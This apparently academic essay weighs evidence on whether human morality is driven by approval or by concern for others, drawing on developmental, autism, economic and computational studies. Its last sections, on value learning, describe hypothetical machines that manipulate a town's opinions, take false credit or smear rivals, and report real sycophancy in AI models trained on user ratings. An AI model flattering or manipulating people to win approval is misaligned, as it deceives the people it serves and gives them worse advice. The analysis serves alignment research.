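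Results for ordinary generosity are mixed. In *Reduced social preferences in autism*, Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012) found that 16 autistic adults donated less than similar non-autistic adults, especially to charities that help people. In *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults*, Forbes, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults divide money with people ranging from someone very close to them to a complete stranger. The autistic adults were more generous toward people they barely knew. The researchers scored each set of choices as an angle, where 45 degrees means taking and giving equal amounts and smaller angles mean keeping more.

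| Recipient | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
|---|---|---|
| Closest person | 40° | 40° |
| Someone they had met but could not name | 8° | 20° |
| Complete stranger | 6° | 15° |

After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant for people they had met but not for strangers. Two earlier studies, in Japan and Germany, had found the same pattern. Forbes and colleagues suggest that autistic people apply norms of fairness more consistently.

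These studies show that people can give to others, and refuse to profit from harm, without measurably responding to an audience. They don't establish that autistic people are more or less moral than others. They also can't show that such people would have acquired the same values without ever receiving praise or blame, since autistic children grow up with both.

### When children begin to manage their reputations

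In *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012) tested 96 children aged about five. Each child had a sheet to fill with stickers, next to a similar sheet for an absent child. In the stealing task, the child was one sticker short and could take the missing one from the other sheet. In the helping task, the child had a spare sticker that the other sheet needed. Some children were alone, while others had a slightly older child watching.

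The researchers also gave 14 chimpanzees a rope that moved food toward or away from another chimpanzee, with or without a dominant male watching.

| Share of trials | Alone | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children took a sticker | 24% | 4% |
| Children gave the spare sticker | 11% | 28% |
| Chimpanzees took food away | 23% | 20% |
| Chimpanzees provided food | 36% | 34% |

Engelmann and colleagues found that five-year-olds clearly stole less when another child watched them. The children also helped more, but this was only a trend (p = 0.07, one-tailed). The researchers used a child as the observer to rule out fear of punishment by an adult, but five-year-olds know that other children tell on them.

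The comparison with chimpanzees is suggestive at best. When a chimpanzee "stole", the food moved to where neither animal could reach it, so the chimpanzee had no temptation to steal that the dominant male's presence could have restrained. The male also had no obvious reason to care whether a lower-ranking female got some grapes.

Five-year-olds can be strategic about whom they impress. Engelmann, Over and colleagues (2013) found in *Young children care more about their reputation with ingroup members* that the children shared more when the child watching could later return the favor, or belonged to the same group, even though the experimenters had just made up the groups.

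Estimates of when this behavior begins vary widely. *Early Reputation Management* reports that a photograph of eyes made even three-year-olds more generous, but two earlier studies of older children had found no effect of drawn eyes, and similar pictures have often failed to influence adults. *The Effect of Direct and Indirect Monitoring on Generosity Among Preschoolers* cites an experiment in which children gave more to a group when real people watched them, but only if they were nine or older. Five is therefore a reasonable estimate for simple tasks, but not a firm boundary.

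### Toddlers who help

Children help long before that age. In 2006 the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello had an adult run into small difficulties, such as dropping a clothespin out of reach, in front of 24 children aged 18 months. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the adult had looked at them or asked. The adult gave no reward or praise. In a follow-up with 20-month-olds, those who had received toys for helping went on to help less than those who had received nothing, while praise made no significant difference.

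Other laboratories have often replicated the basic result, including with children in India and Peru. But how much toddlers help depends on the circumstances. In 2014, Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck found that toddlers helped an adult much more after the two had rolled a ball back and forth than after each had played with a ball separately. Toddlers are also much less willing to help when it means giving up something of their own.

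In a well-known 2007 study, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that infants preferred a puppet that had helped another puppet up a hill to one that had pushed it down. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with a final sample of 567 infants, 49 percent chose the helper, about what would be expected by chance. This result counts against the idea that infants judge other people's morals, but not against the finding that toddlers help.

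Helping at 18 months is stronger evidence against calculation about reputation than against a simple pleasure in approval, because a child that young probably can't plan what others will think of her but may still enjoy a smile. Robert Hepach and colleagues addressed this in 2012 by measuring two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with emotional arousal. The children's pupils shrank after an adult got help, whether from the child or from someone else, and stayed wide if nobody helped. A child who wanted credit should have been disappointed when someone else helped instead. The same group later reported that toddlers helped about as much when the adult couldn't see them. These two findings are the best evidence here that concern for others doesn't depend on approval, though they come from small samples and largely from one research group.

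### Byrnes's Approval Reward

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who tries to work out which basic drives the human brain contains, proposed an innate drive that he calls Approval Reward. In his account, people feel pleasure when their friends, or people they admire, seem to feel good about them or what they are doing, and displeasure when these people disapprove. Imagining the reaction produces a weaker version of the same feeling.

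Most of what is distinctive in the theory concerns imagined approval. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may think about how he looks to others 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, because each thought brings a little pleasure. On this account, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels some pride in wearing a pair even when they can't see him. He follows his friends' norms for the same reason. He copies the norms of people he admires rather than any he happens to encounter, just as 13-year-olds imitate 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

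Byrnes also uses the drive to explain which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire the outdoors, she will probably say that she really wants to walk and that reading is a weakness. If they admire learning, she will probably say the reverse. Byrnes thinks this happens because when she thinks about herself, she pictures herself as others would see her, and the picture feels better when it shows something they admire. He prefers this explanation to the theory that people evolved a special instinct for self-deception.

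If he is right, people state their moral values sincerely, but they came to hold those values in large part because the values won approval. Even Smith's person who wants to be praiseworthy without being praised would be enjoying the approval of imagined admirers. Approval still need not be that person's goal, just as a child who learned the piano for her parents' praise may end up loving music.

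Byrnes distinguishes Approval Reward from Sympathy Reward, which is pleasure in a friend's happiness and distress at her suffering. He thinks one brain circuit produces both, but they respond to different things. Suppose a man has good news for his friend Zoe. Sympathy Reward makes him glad that she will be happy, whoever tells her, while Approval Reward makes him want to tell her himself, so that she feels happy while thinking of him. Approval Reward can also lead people to claim credit, hide mistakes and flatter their friends, which sympathy alone would give them little reason to do. Hepach's two-year-olds relaxed no matter who helped, which looks more like sympathy than a desire for approval.

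Someone who thinks prestige is always the goal would say that the man wants Zoe to admire him more in the future. Byrnes thinks her happiness at hearing the news from the man is enough to motivate him, and that any later admiration is a bonus. Byrnes considers this a minor disagreement, because the two theories predict nearly the same behavior. Their predictions might differ if Zoe were dying, since the man could then gain no lasting admiration from her.

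In a 2015 review, Cameron Anderson, John Hildreth and Laura Howland argued that the desire for status, by which they meant something close to prestige, is a fundamental human motive rather than a by-product of wanting to belong. People's self-esteem, well-being and health appear to depend on their status, and people in many cultures watch for threats to it and prefer settings where they rank higher. This is good evidence that people want status, but much weaker evidence that status explains moral conduct, because people can also gain respect through skill, wealth or beauty.

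Much of Byrnes's theory is conjecture, as he acknowledges. Experiments support the claims that people behave differently in front of an audience and that they enjoy praise. But nobody has identified the groups of neurons that he thinks mark others as friends or enemies, and the figure of 10,000 is a guess. The claim that the drive is innate also needs more support. Adults smile at babies while feeding and comforting them, so babies could learn to like approval the way people learn to like money.

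The theory is especially hard to test on private conduct. Byrnes expects Approval Reward to restrain people a little even when they are certain that nobody will find out, just as someone sitting on a sealed box may feel anxious about a giant spider inside that they know can't escape. In the earlier example of 40 choices, approval by an imagined observer fitted the record exactly as well as the goal of helping. Autistic adults' private generosity might count against the theory if they feel little Approval Reward, but Byrnes has speculated that some autistic people avoid attention because they react to it too strongly, so he could interpret the evidence differently.

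### How people start to punish

One reader objected that Approval Reward could keep people punishing those who break norms but can't explain by itself why they began. If everyone already knows that people punish what they dislike, a woman can show that she values honesty by punishing a liar. But if nobody has ever seen such a punishment, onlookers won't know what hers means, and she can't expect their approval for it.

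Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. First, people get angry at those who make their lives worse. If Alice wants pizza and her sister Beth argues for sushi, Beth is spoiling Alice's evening, and Alice may treat her a little like an enemy. Everyone learns from many such quarrels that anger at a person usually means dislike of what that person is doing. Second, suppose Carol wants to impress Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at someone for lying, Doris will infer that Carol values honesty too, and Carol enjoys that thought.

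The reader found this plausible, though Byrnes had not worked out how the first step happens in the brain. The reply also concedes that punishment begins with anger over things people want for other reasons, and that approval spreads it afterward. A similar concession was needed to explain why audiences approve of helping rather than of something else.

### Psychopathy as a test case

Psychopathy is a personality pattern marked by callousness and lack of guilt, often together with charm. Byrnes suggests that psychopaths have unusually low bodily arousal, which weakens both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward but leaves drives such as hunger intact. If he is right, psychopathy does not show what people are like when only the desire for approval is missing. He uses the weakened Approval Reward to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that such people often appeal to pity. Most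 people dislike looking pathetic, but someone indifferent to admiration can use pity freely.

If psychopaths lack both a desire for approval and feelings such as sympathy and guilt, we can't infer from their misconduct which of these normally prevents it. But the standard checklist for psychopathy includes a grandiose sense of self-worth, and many people who score high on the checklist seem eager to impress. They are charming in public and ruthless in private, as we would expect of people who want admiration but have little sympathy or guilt. This is some evidence that a desire for approval isn't enough for ordinary decency, but it is not strong, because psychopaths also tend to be impulsive and researchers have often studied them in prisons.

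Even psychopaths' lack of sympathy may not mean they are completely unable to feel it. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed psychopathic offenders films of hands hurting or caressing each other. The offenders' brains responded less than other people's, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the films felt.

### Following norms for their own sake

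Some theorists think people have a basic motive to follow the norms they have absorbed, apart from any desire for approval. In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a driver who keeps to 55 miles an hour only to avoid a ticket and speeds up as soon as she knows no police are near. Someone who has internalized a norm, by contrast, keeps following it when the incentives disappear and often has to make an effort to break it.

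Kelly sets out four views of where the motivation to follow norms comes from and doesn't choose between them. It may come from basic emotions such as anger and disgust, which the mind attaches to particular rules. It may draw on a wider set of motives, including children's tendency to imitate others. It may grow out of good and bad feelings that are more basic than emotions. Or it may itself be basic.

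Byrnes's theory resembles the second view, with imagined approval as the main component. Kelly thinks that defenders of the fourth view may have to rule out every other motive that could explain the same behavior. This is difficult because a person with a basic motive to follow norms and a person who constantly imagines approval will usually do the same things.

Young children provide one of the more promising tests. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple games, then had a puppet play them wrong. The three-year-olds in particular objected, sometimes telling the puppet that the game didn't go like that. The puppet's mistake harmed nobody, so the kind of anger in Byrnes's reply doesn't easily explain their protests. But adults were in the room, and the children may have wanted to please the one who had taught them the rules.

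## Models that estimate the weight people put on approval

To estimate how much approval and concern for others each matter, some economists and cognitive scientists put both into a single utility function and find the weights that best explain people's choices. Comparing groups of people can show that approval and other things matter, but not how much each one does.

### How payment can reduce giving

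Bénabou and Tirole's equation, which appeared earlier in simplified form, is a good place to start. The full version includes a payment, y, for each unit of help:

U(a) = (v + m·y)·a − C(a) + x·[p·E(v | a, y) − q·E(m | a, y)]

As before, v is how much a person cares about the cause, and C(a) is the burden of giving an amount of help a. The bracketed term is her reputation, with weight p on looking generous, weight q on not looking greedy, and visibility x. The new term, m·y, is what the payment is worth to her, where m is how much she cares about money. Observers now take the payment into account when they judge her.

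Bénabou and Tirole solve this for the case where each further unit of help is harder than the last, with C(a) = k·a²/2, and where v and m vary independently from person to person along bell curves. Average help is then

(average v + y·average m)/k + x·p·r(y) − x·q·h(y)

where r(y) = 1/(1 + θ²y²) and h(y) = θ²y/(1 + θ²y²), and θ is the spread of m across people divided by the spread of v.

If k is 1, observers raise their estimate of a person's concern by r(y) for each extra unit of help they see. Without payment, people who help more must care more, so r is 1. If people vary as much in their love of money as in their concern for the cause (θ = 1), a payment of 1 lowers r to 0.5, because half of the variation in help now comes from love of money.

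Suppose that k and the averages of v and m are all 1, that the weight on looking generous, x·p, is 4, and that nobody minds looking greedy.

| Payment per unit | Help due to concern | Help due to payment | Help due to looking generous | Average help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

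A payment of 1 or 2 reduces help because it makes helping look less generous, which discourages people more than the money encourages them. Only a payment above about 3.7 produces more help than no payment. If people mind looking greedy, even a tiny payment can reduce help. With a weight of 2 on not looking greedy and none on looking generous, average help falls from 1 to 0.7 when the payment rises from 0 to 0.5.

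The weight on looking generous is 4 in every row of the table, but it accounts for 80 percent of the help when there is no payment and 9 percent when the payment is 3. The share of a person's moral conduct that is due to approval can therefore change even when their motives stay the same. A researcher predicting behavior in a new situation needs the weight, since the share in one experiment can be a poor guide.

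As evidence, Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which Mellström and Johannesson asked 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent when offered about $7, and 53 percent when they could give the $7 to a cancer charity. The figures for men were 28, 37 and 33 percent, and the rise with payment was not statistically significant. The model fits this pattern if women put more weight than men on looking caring. That is plausible, but nobody measured the weights separately. The groups were also small, with about 40 people in each if they were equal in size.

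Publicity has a similar drawback when people differ in how much they care about their image, because observers are more likely to suspect that a very visible good deed was done for show. Doubling the size of a donor plaque in a hospital lobby should therefore less than double its effect on donations.

### Why so many people give exactly half

In ordinary dictator games, 20 to 30 percent of people give away exactly half the money. Hardly anyone gives more, and gifts just below half are often rarer than smaller ones. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) shows that a taste for fairness alone doesn't explain this pattern.

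Suppose a player with $10 gives x dollars and gets utility (10 − x) − t·(x − 5)², where t is how much she cares about fairness. She maximizes her utility by giving 5 − 1/(2t) dollars, which is $4 if t is 0.5, $4.50 if t is 1 and $4.90 if t is 5. However much she cares, she never gives the full $5, because the last few cents hardly make the split any fairer. When t is 5, raising the gift from $4.90 to $5 costs her 10 cents but removes unfairness that matters to her only as much as 5 cents. The same holds for any smooth taste for fairness, so such a model can produce a spike in gifts at $5 only with a special assumption, such as a kink in the utility function at exactly $5.

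Andreoni and Bernheim add a desire to look fair:

U = F(1 − s, i) + t·G(s − ½)

Here s is the share given away and 1 − s is the share kept. The player's image, i, is how much the audience thinks she cares about fairness. F rises with both the money she keeps and her image, and G is highest when the split is equal.

Each player now gives a little more than she otherwise would, to avoid looking like someone who cares less about fairness. This raises gifts until the players who care most cluster at exactly half. They have no reason to give more, because a gift of 60 percent is also unfair, and fair-minded people dislike it more than others do. Anyone who gave slightly less than half would save a few cents but would no longer pass for one of the fairest people, which explains why such gifts are rare.

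The two economists tested this by letting chance set the gift at a low amount with a known probability. The recipient could not tell whether chance or the player had chosen the amount. Suppose chance forces a gift of $0 half the time, and 30 percent of players would choose $0 themselves. Out of 100 recipients, 50 would get nothing by chance and 15 by the player's choice. A recipient who got nothing could then be only 23 percent sure that the player was selfish, whereas he would be certain if players always chose the gift.

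If players care about their image, some should abandon the equal split and give the amount that chance sometimes imposes, so that their gift looks as if it could have been forced. This should produce a second spike at the imposed amount, which should move when that amount changes. As forced gifts become more common, the second spike should grow and the spike at half should shrink. Andreoni and Bernheim found all of these patterns. A player who cared only about the final division would have no reason to match the forced amount, since it has no effect on what she can give when the choice is hers. This is the same kind of excuse-seeking as in the experiments on avoiding information, but here the theory predicts exactly which amount people will choose.

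The theory still depends on a real taste for fairness. If nobody cared about fairness (t = 0 for everyone) and everyone knew it, observers would learn nothing about a giver from an equal split, so nobody would bother to make one. Bénabou and Tirole's model has the same feature, because observers can't learn who cares more about a cause if everyone cares equally. In both models, people can gain a good image only because some people have, or at least seem to have, the motive that others want credit for. This is an argument against approval being the only goal behind moral conduct, but it could still be the largest.

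Andreoni and Bernheim also take the standard of fairness as given. They note that a different standard may apply when players have earned the money, and that their theory can allow for this but doesn't explain it.

### Households warned of a fundraiser

Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier estimated the weights in dollars in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012). Fundraisers went door to door in towns near Chicago, collecting for a local children's hospital or an out-of-state charity. Some households first found a flyer on their doorknob with the time of the visit. Some of these flyers included a box that households could tick to ask not to be disturbed.

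The flyers help separate two reasons for giving. Someone who enjoys giving should be more likely to be at home when she knows a fundraiser is coming, while someone who gives because it is hard to say no should arrange to be out. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When it included the box, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. Pressure therefore seems to explain small gifts more than large ones.

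In the economists' model, a household gets some satisfaction from what the charity receives and suffers some discomfort from refusing to give, which shrinks steadily as the gift grows and disappears at $10. They estimate that refusing the local charity outright was as unpleasant as losing $3.80, and refusing the out-of-state one was as unpleasant as losing $1.40.

If refusing causes $3.80 worth of discomfort, each dollar given, up to $10, relieves 38 cents' worth. A man who values each dollar the hospital receives at 70 cents wouldn't mail it a check, because he would lose 30 cents on every dollar. At the door, however, each dollar brings him 70 cents of satisfaction and 38 cents of relief, so he gives $10. He ends up $3 worse off than if he had missed the visit, but better off than if he had refused. His neighbor, who values each of the hospital's dollars at $1.20, also gives $10 and is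 glad that the fundraiser came. Because their gifts are identical, the two men can be distinguished only by their response to a flyer announcing the visit, which leads the first to go out and the second to stay home.

The economists conclude that the visits left households worse off on average. But the estimate for social pressure may include more than a dislike of the fundraiser's disapproval. Some people may feel guilty about refusing a children's hospital whatever the fundraiser thinks, and they can avoid that guilt too by not answering the door. The model has terms for altruism and pressure but none for conscience, so this guilt would add to the estimate for pressure. Either disapproval or guilt could explain why the estimate is higher for the local hospital.

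### Wasting money to look impartial

Kleiman-Weiner, Shaw and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Constructing Social Preferences From Anticipated Judgments*, tested whether a term for other people's opinions improves a model's fit. They asked participants to imagine dividing bonuses between two employees who did the same job equally well. Participants could give $1,000 to one and $100 to the other, or give both the same amount, which ranged from nothing to $1,100.

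When the equal bonus was $0, almost half of the 89 participants chose it, so the employees missed out on $1,100 in total. When it was $100, more than 75 percent chose it, although the unequal bonuses would have given one employee $900 more and the other no less. A separate group judged that someone who chose the unequal bonuses probably liked one employee better.

In simplified form, the researchers' model of the person choosing is

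U = value of the bonuses − w₁·inequality − w₂·P(biased | choice)

The last factor is the probability that the chooser is biased, as judged by an observer who sees the choice. The model computes this probability by inferring from the choice which motives might have produced it. The model explained 82 percent of the variation in choices across conditions without this factor and 97 percent with it.

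An extra term always improves the fit to the data used for fitting, so the researchers also fitted both models to random halves of the data and tested them on the other halves. The full model explained 96 percent of the variation in the held-out data, compared with 74 percent for the model without the term. This test serves the same purpose as an explicit penalty for complexity, since a useless term would have made the predictions no better or slightly worse. The estimated weight was also large. It implies that people would be about 57 times as likely to choose an option that was certain to look impartial as an otherwise equally good option that was certain to look biased.

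In a second experiment, participants could also flip a coin to decide who got the $1,000. They flipped the coin instead of wasting the money, and observers did not regard the coin flip as biased. This result fits a desire to be impartial as well as it fits a desire to look impartial, because a coin flip removes favoritism. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared a model in which people care about appearing biased with one in which they don't, but did not include a model in which people care about bias itself. They don't assume that people are deliberately signaling to others, and suggest that people may be trying to maintain their self-image.

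One result suggests that wanting to look unbiased is not the whole explanation. When Alex had the better work evaluation, observers still thought equal bonuses looked the least biased. Yet more than 70 percent of participants turned down equal bonuses of $1,000 or more and gave $1,000 to the better employee and $100 to the other. This choice looked more biased and wasted at least $900, but participants apparently thought the better employee deserved more. All these choices were hypothetical, and participants had no money of their own at stake.

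### Viewers' guesses about players' motives

People also apply something like these models to one another. In the British game show *Golden Balls*, two players each secretly choose to split a jackpot or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing never earns a player less money than splitting, but players, who are watched by a studio audience and viewers at home, split about half the time.

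Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, modeled how observers infer what such players want and predict how they will feel. The model gives players three basic preferences: to get money, to avoid getting more than the other player, and to avoid getting less. It adds a preference about reputation for each of these. A player may want others to think that she isn't greedy, for instance, or that she doesn't take advantage of people. The model calculates how splitting would affect her reputation from what an observer would infer about her basic preferences if she split. The preferences about reputation count for more when the jackpot is larger.

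Observers thought that a player who split cared more about not seeming greedy, and that one who stole cared more about seeming a strong competitor who was hard to exploit. Reputation can therefore help explain either choice, which makes the model flexible but makes it hard to use a single choice as evidence against reputation as a motive.

The researchers used 554 observers' predictions of 20 emotions, such as envy, guilt and gratitude, to teach the model how to translate preferences into emotions. They tested it on another 1,512 observers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the full model scored 0.854, and a version in which players cared only about money scored 0.663. That version left out both fairness and reputation, so the difference doesn't show how much the reputation terms contributed.

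Another limitation is that Houlihan and colleagues set out to model what observers believe about players, not what players actually want. They note that much simpler models can predict the players' choices. A penalty for complexity might well remove the reputation terms from a model of the choices alone. Their model is better evidence that observers treat reputation and fairness as ordinary reasons for action and attribute both to the same person.

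People can be mistaken about how much they and others care about status. Bénabou and Tirole mention an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people who said that environmental performance mattered a great deal to them in a car and social status very little. They said roughly the opposite about their neighbors or fellow citizens. Car dealers' opinions fell in between. People seem to overestimate their own principles, other people's vanity, or both. A machine that learned human motives by asking people would therefore get different answers depending on whom it asked about.

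Other models of this kind have no reputation term. Davis, Carlson and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying social partners through indirect prosociality*, studied what people infer about someone who chooses first from a supply of snacks and leaves the rest for another person. Their model has one weight for the chooser's own enjoyment and another for the other person's, and it matched participants' judgments across four experiments. They focused on indirect kindness because it raises less suspicion. A subway rider who offers a pregnant woman his seat may want to look helpful, while one who leaves the seat empty for her seems less concerned with credit. But a chooser who leaves the last cupcake may also want to look considerate, and because the model has no term for that motive, it can only attribute her choice to concern for the other person.

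### Learning whose welfare counts

*Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how a child might work out, from the few examples she sees, how much weight the adults around her give to different people. It represents a person's moral theory as a set of weights on principles, such as helping relatives, helping members of one's group and helping everyone. The child infers the weights from what adults do and can then apply them to people she has never met.

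A child in the model does not have to adopt the weights she infers. She moves toward the values of people she cares about, on the principle "We value the values of those we value", and adjusts her theory to fit her own attachments. *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence* (Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) presents simulations with 20 people and six principles. If a child whose caregiver values only a narrow circle becomes attached to an outsider who doesn't return favors, no narrower principle can justify her feelings, so she comes to put a high weight on everyone. When the simulated children could not adjust their theories to their attachments, a society with narrow values did not become significantly more impartial.

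This model does not include approval as a possible goal. Reputation affects only who receives help, since one principle favors people who have been helpful. The simulations therefore can't show that approval is unnecessary for learning morality, and the researchers did not fit them to real children's choices. But they do offer an alternative to Byrnes's theory, in which people take on the values of those they admire because imagined approval feels good. In the simulations, a child ends up with much the same values as her caregiver without wanting the caregiver's approval.

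### A comparison of 476 utility functions

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) is the largest comparison of this kind, with 476 utility functions tested on the same data. Seventy-three students repeatedly chose one of two ways to divide points between themselves and another player, and predicted each other's choices. The computer drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different pairs of divisions. This variety matters because many functions predict the same choices for the few divisions that experimenters usually offer.

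To rank the functions, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k·ln(n) + 2·L

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of responses and L is how badly the function predicted them (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave them). Lower scores are better. With 6,880 responses, each extra parameter adds 8.8 points, so it has to earn its place by improving the predictions. In the terms of the simplicity-weighted score, each parameter takes about 6.4 bits to describe.

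The best function had seven parameters:

U = s·(own gain)^c₁ + h·(other's gain)^c₂ − e·(shortfall)^c₃ − g·(lead)^c₃

The gains are how much more each player would get from this option than from the alternative. The shortfall is how far the chooser would be behind the other player, and the lead is how far ahead. The weights s, h, e and g stand for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and the exponents let large amounts count more or less than proportionally. Dropping altruism worsened the score by about 442 points, or roughly 320 bits, far more than the saving from having fewer parameters. Among functions that differed only in whether they included altruism, including it improved the score by 433 points on average.

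On this evidence, a short, purely selfish function performs much worse than longer ones, even after a penalty for complexity. But Stanley and colleagues deliberately considered only preferences about who gets what. None of the 476 functions had a term for approval, reputation or self-image, so the study didn't test altruism against those motives.

The fitted weights varied widely among students. The average weight on self-interest was 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.37, and the average weight on altruism was 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The paper gives two different figures for the share of students with a negative weight on altruism, 27 percent in the introduction and 51 percent in the results. Either would be a surprising amount of spite, but some of it is probably error. When the researchers tested their method on simulated players with known weights, the estimates of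 altruism had a correlation of only 0.755 with the true values. The students were also playing for points, with eight seconds per decision. They met the same partners repeatedly, so some apparent spite may have been retaliation.

### Approval mistaken for altruism

A model that omits approval can count the desire for it as altruism. Suppose a woman values each point that another player receives at 0.20 of a point for herself, and values the approval she expects for giving it at another 0.15. A model with no approval term would estimate her altruism at 0.35. Adding the term won't help if the other player always sees her choice, because any two weights that sum to 0.35 would predict the same behavior. The extra parameter wouldn't improve the model's fit, so a penalty for complexity would favor the model without it, even though that model's "altruism" weight combines both motives.

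A researcher could just as easily make the opposite error. If their first model included a desire for approval but not altruism, they would attribute the whole 0.35 to approval and find that adding altruism didn't improve the model.

The only way to separate the two motives is to vary the audience, or what the audience can infer, while keeping the benefit to the other person the same. If the woman's choices imply a weight of 0.20 in private and 0.35 in public, the difference of 0.15 can be attributed to approval. Andreoni and Bernheim's forced gifts and the flyers near Chicago both vary these conditions, whereas the students choosing between random divisions always had the same audience. Even then, the private 0.20 may include concern for self-image or an imagined observer, unless the model has terms for those and the experiment can distinguish them.

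The studies that vary the audience suggest mixed motives. People followed the forced amount when they could hide behind it, which concern for fairness alone does not explain. Pressure cannot be the only motive either, because some households kept giving after a flyer had made it easy to avoid the fundraiser. The mixture also seems to differ a great deal from person to person. Averaging the weights of the man who gives $10 to escape embarrassment and the neighbor who is glad to be asked would wrongly describe both as giving partly for each reason.

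## What a value learner would take from this evidence

Most of the moral conduct a machine could learn from is public, because secret good deeds leave few records. In public, people who want approval and people who want to help usually do the same things, so a machine could easily infer the wrong goal. This mistake does little harm while the machine only predicts what people will do, but it could do a great deal of harm once the machine acts on their behalf.

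### Three ways to spend $100,000

Suppose the hospital donor trusts a machine to spend $100,000 for her, and the machine has concluded that she wants approval. It considers three plans. It could pay for pain treatment for 100 children without anyone finding out who paid. It could publicize her as the founder of a ward that other people financed. Or it could send persuasive messages to the town's 1,000 residents until they admire her whatever she does. The payoffs below are invented, and a point of approval means that one resident thinks well of her for a year.

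| Plan | Children relieved of pain | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for treatment in secret | 100 | 0 |
| Take credit for other people's ward | 0 | 50 |
| Persuade the town to admire her whatever she does | 0 | 1,000 |

The secret treatment is the best plan if she wants to help but the worst if she wants approval, in which case the machine should start persuading the town.

In everyday life, winning approval and helping others rarely conflict. Someone who visits a sick neighbor or returns extra change to a cashier does both. But suppose that one plan in a thousand wins more approval than any honest plan while helping nobody. A person who considers ten plans has about a 1 percent chance of finding one. A machine that considers 10,000 should find about ten, and if approval is its goal, it will pick one of them. The approval goal could therefore look harmless through years of a person's ordinary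 choices and still cause problems in a machine that searches far more plans.

The machine could avoid this by seeking the approval that residents would give, by their present standards, if they knew all the facts. It would then gain nothing from false credit or persuasion, and would choose the secret treatment. This goal is close to what Smith called praiseworthiness. Specifying present standards and full knowledge adds only a few bits to the goal's description, but the donor has never had the power to rewrite a town's opinions, so her record may contain no evidence that she would want these conditions. A method that penalizes longer descriptions would then leave them out. Including them would also tie the machine to the town's present standards, even the mistaken ones.

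AI systems that learn from human approval have already learned to flatter. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering, and the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, flattering answers made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel, yet participants rated those answers as better. The parallel isn't exact, because these models win approval from the user, not for the user. But they show that when training rewards approval, a model can win it without giving good advice, even though the two usually go together.

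### When everyone's machine seeks status

A machine that inferred a desire for status would have another problem, because rank is relative. Suppose each of the 1,000 residents has a machine that spends $1,000 on raising its owner's rank. If the machines are equally good at this, everyone keeps the same rank and the town has spent $1 million. A machine could also raise its owner's rank by ruining her rivals' reputations.

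A single machine serving the whole town would do no better. The average rank of 1,000 people is 500.5 whether they are thriving or starving, so the machine would rate both outcomes equally. It could raise the residents' average standing only by adding people below them. If it created 9,000 artificial residents whom everyone looked down on, the average original resident would rise from the 50th percentile to the 95th.

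People partly escape competition for status by belonging to many groups. The best player in a chess club and the best baker on the street can both feel they rank first. A machine could help people find or start such groups, but this would work only for people who don't mind going unrecognized outside them.

### Values that competition magnifies

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, considers morality "in large part a status game". In 2021 Dai complained that many alignment researchers imagine that everyone is, like them, aware that they may be wrong about morality and eager to work out what they really value. A machine could help such people by keeping them safe and giving them time to think, but Dai doubts that most people are like this.

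In a comment on *reminder morality is unsolved*, Dai argues that competition for status often magnifies an arbitrary part of human values. In China, for example, respect for parents grew more demanding until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. Dai adds that such changes feel like moral progress to the people involved. Giving them machines that faithfully serve their values could then be as disastrous as losing control of the machines, because in both cases essentially random values would shape the future. Some people might even ask their machines to remove any remaining doubts about their own morality.

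Dai's argument allows for people who do right without seeking status at the time. A man might come to believe in an extreme duty to his parents because his neighbors compete over it, and then sincerely follow it when he is alone. Private generosity is therefore little evidence against the argument. How audiences treat extreme virtue is more relevant, but the evidence on that is mixed. Students in some experiments chose the largest contributors as leaders, but in others they wanted to expel members who gave much more than everyone else. Such resentment would tend to stop the competition before it became absurd.

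Dai also quoted a figure from the journalist Will Storr's book on status, that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in the United States were anonymous. This is very weak evidence about donors' motives, because living donors usually give to someone they know, so few of them could have stayed anonymous.

Kosoy disagreed with Dai. She thinks people's real values are largely genetic and fixed, and that moral reasoning and status competition mostly determine which values they pretend to have. She takes a person's real values to be those that make the person look most like a rational agent, which is the idea behind her scoring rule. She thinks these values include some concern for other people's happiness, but that each person cares far more about some people than about others. Dai replied that weak concern of this kind hasn't stopped people from committing atrocities in the name of morality.

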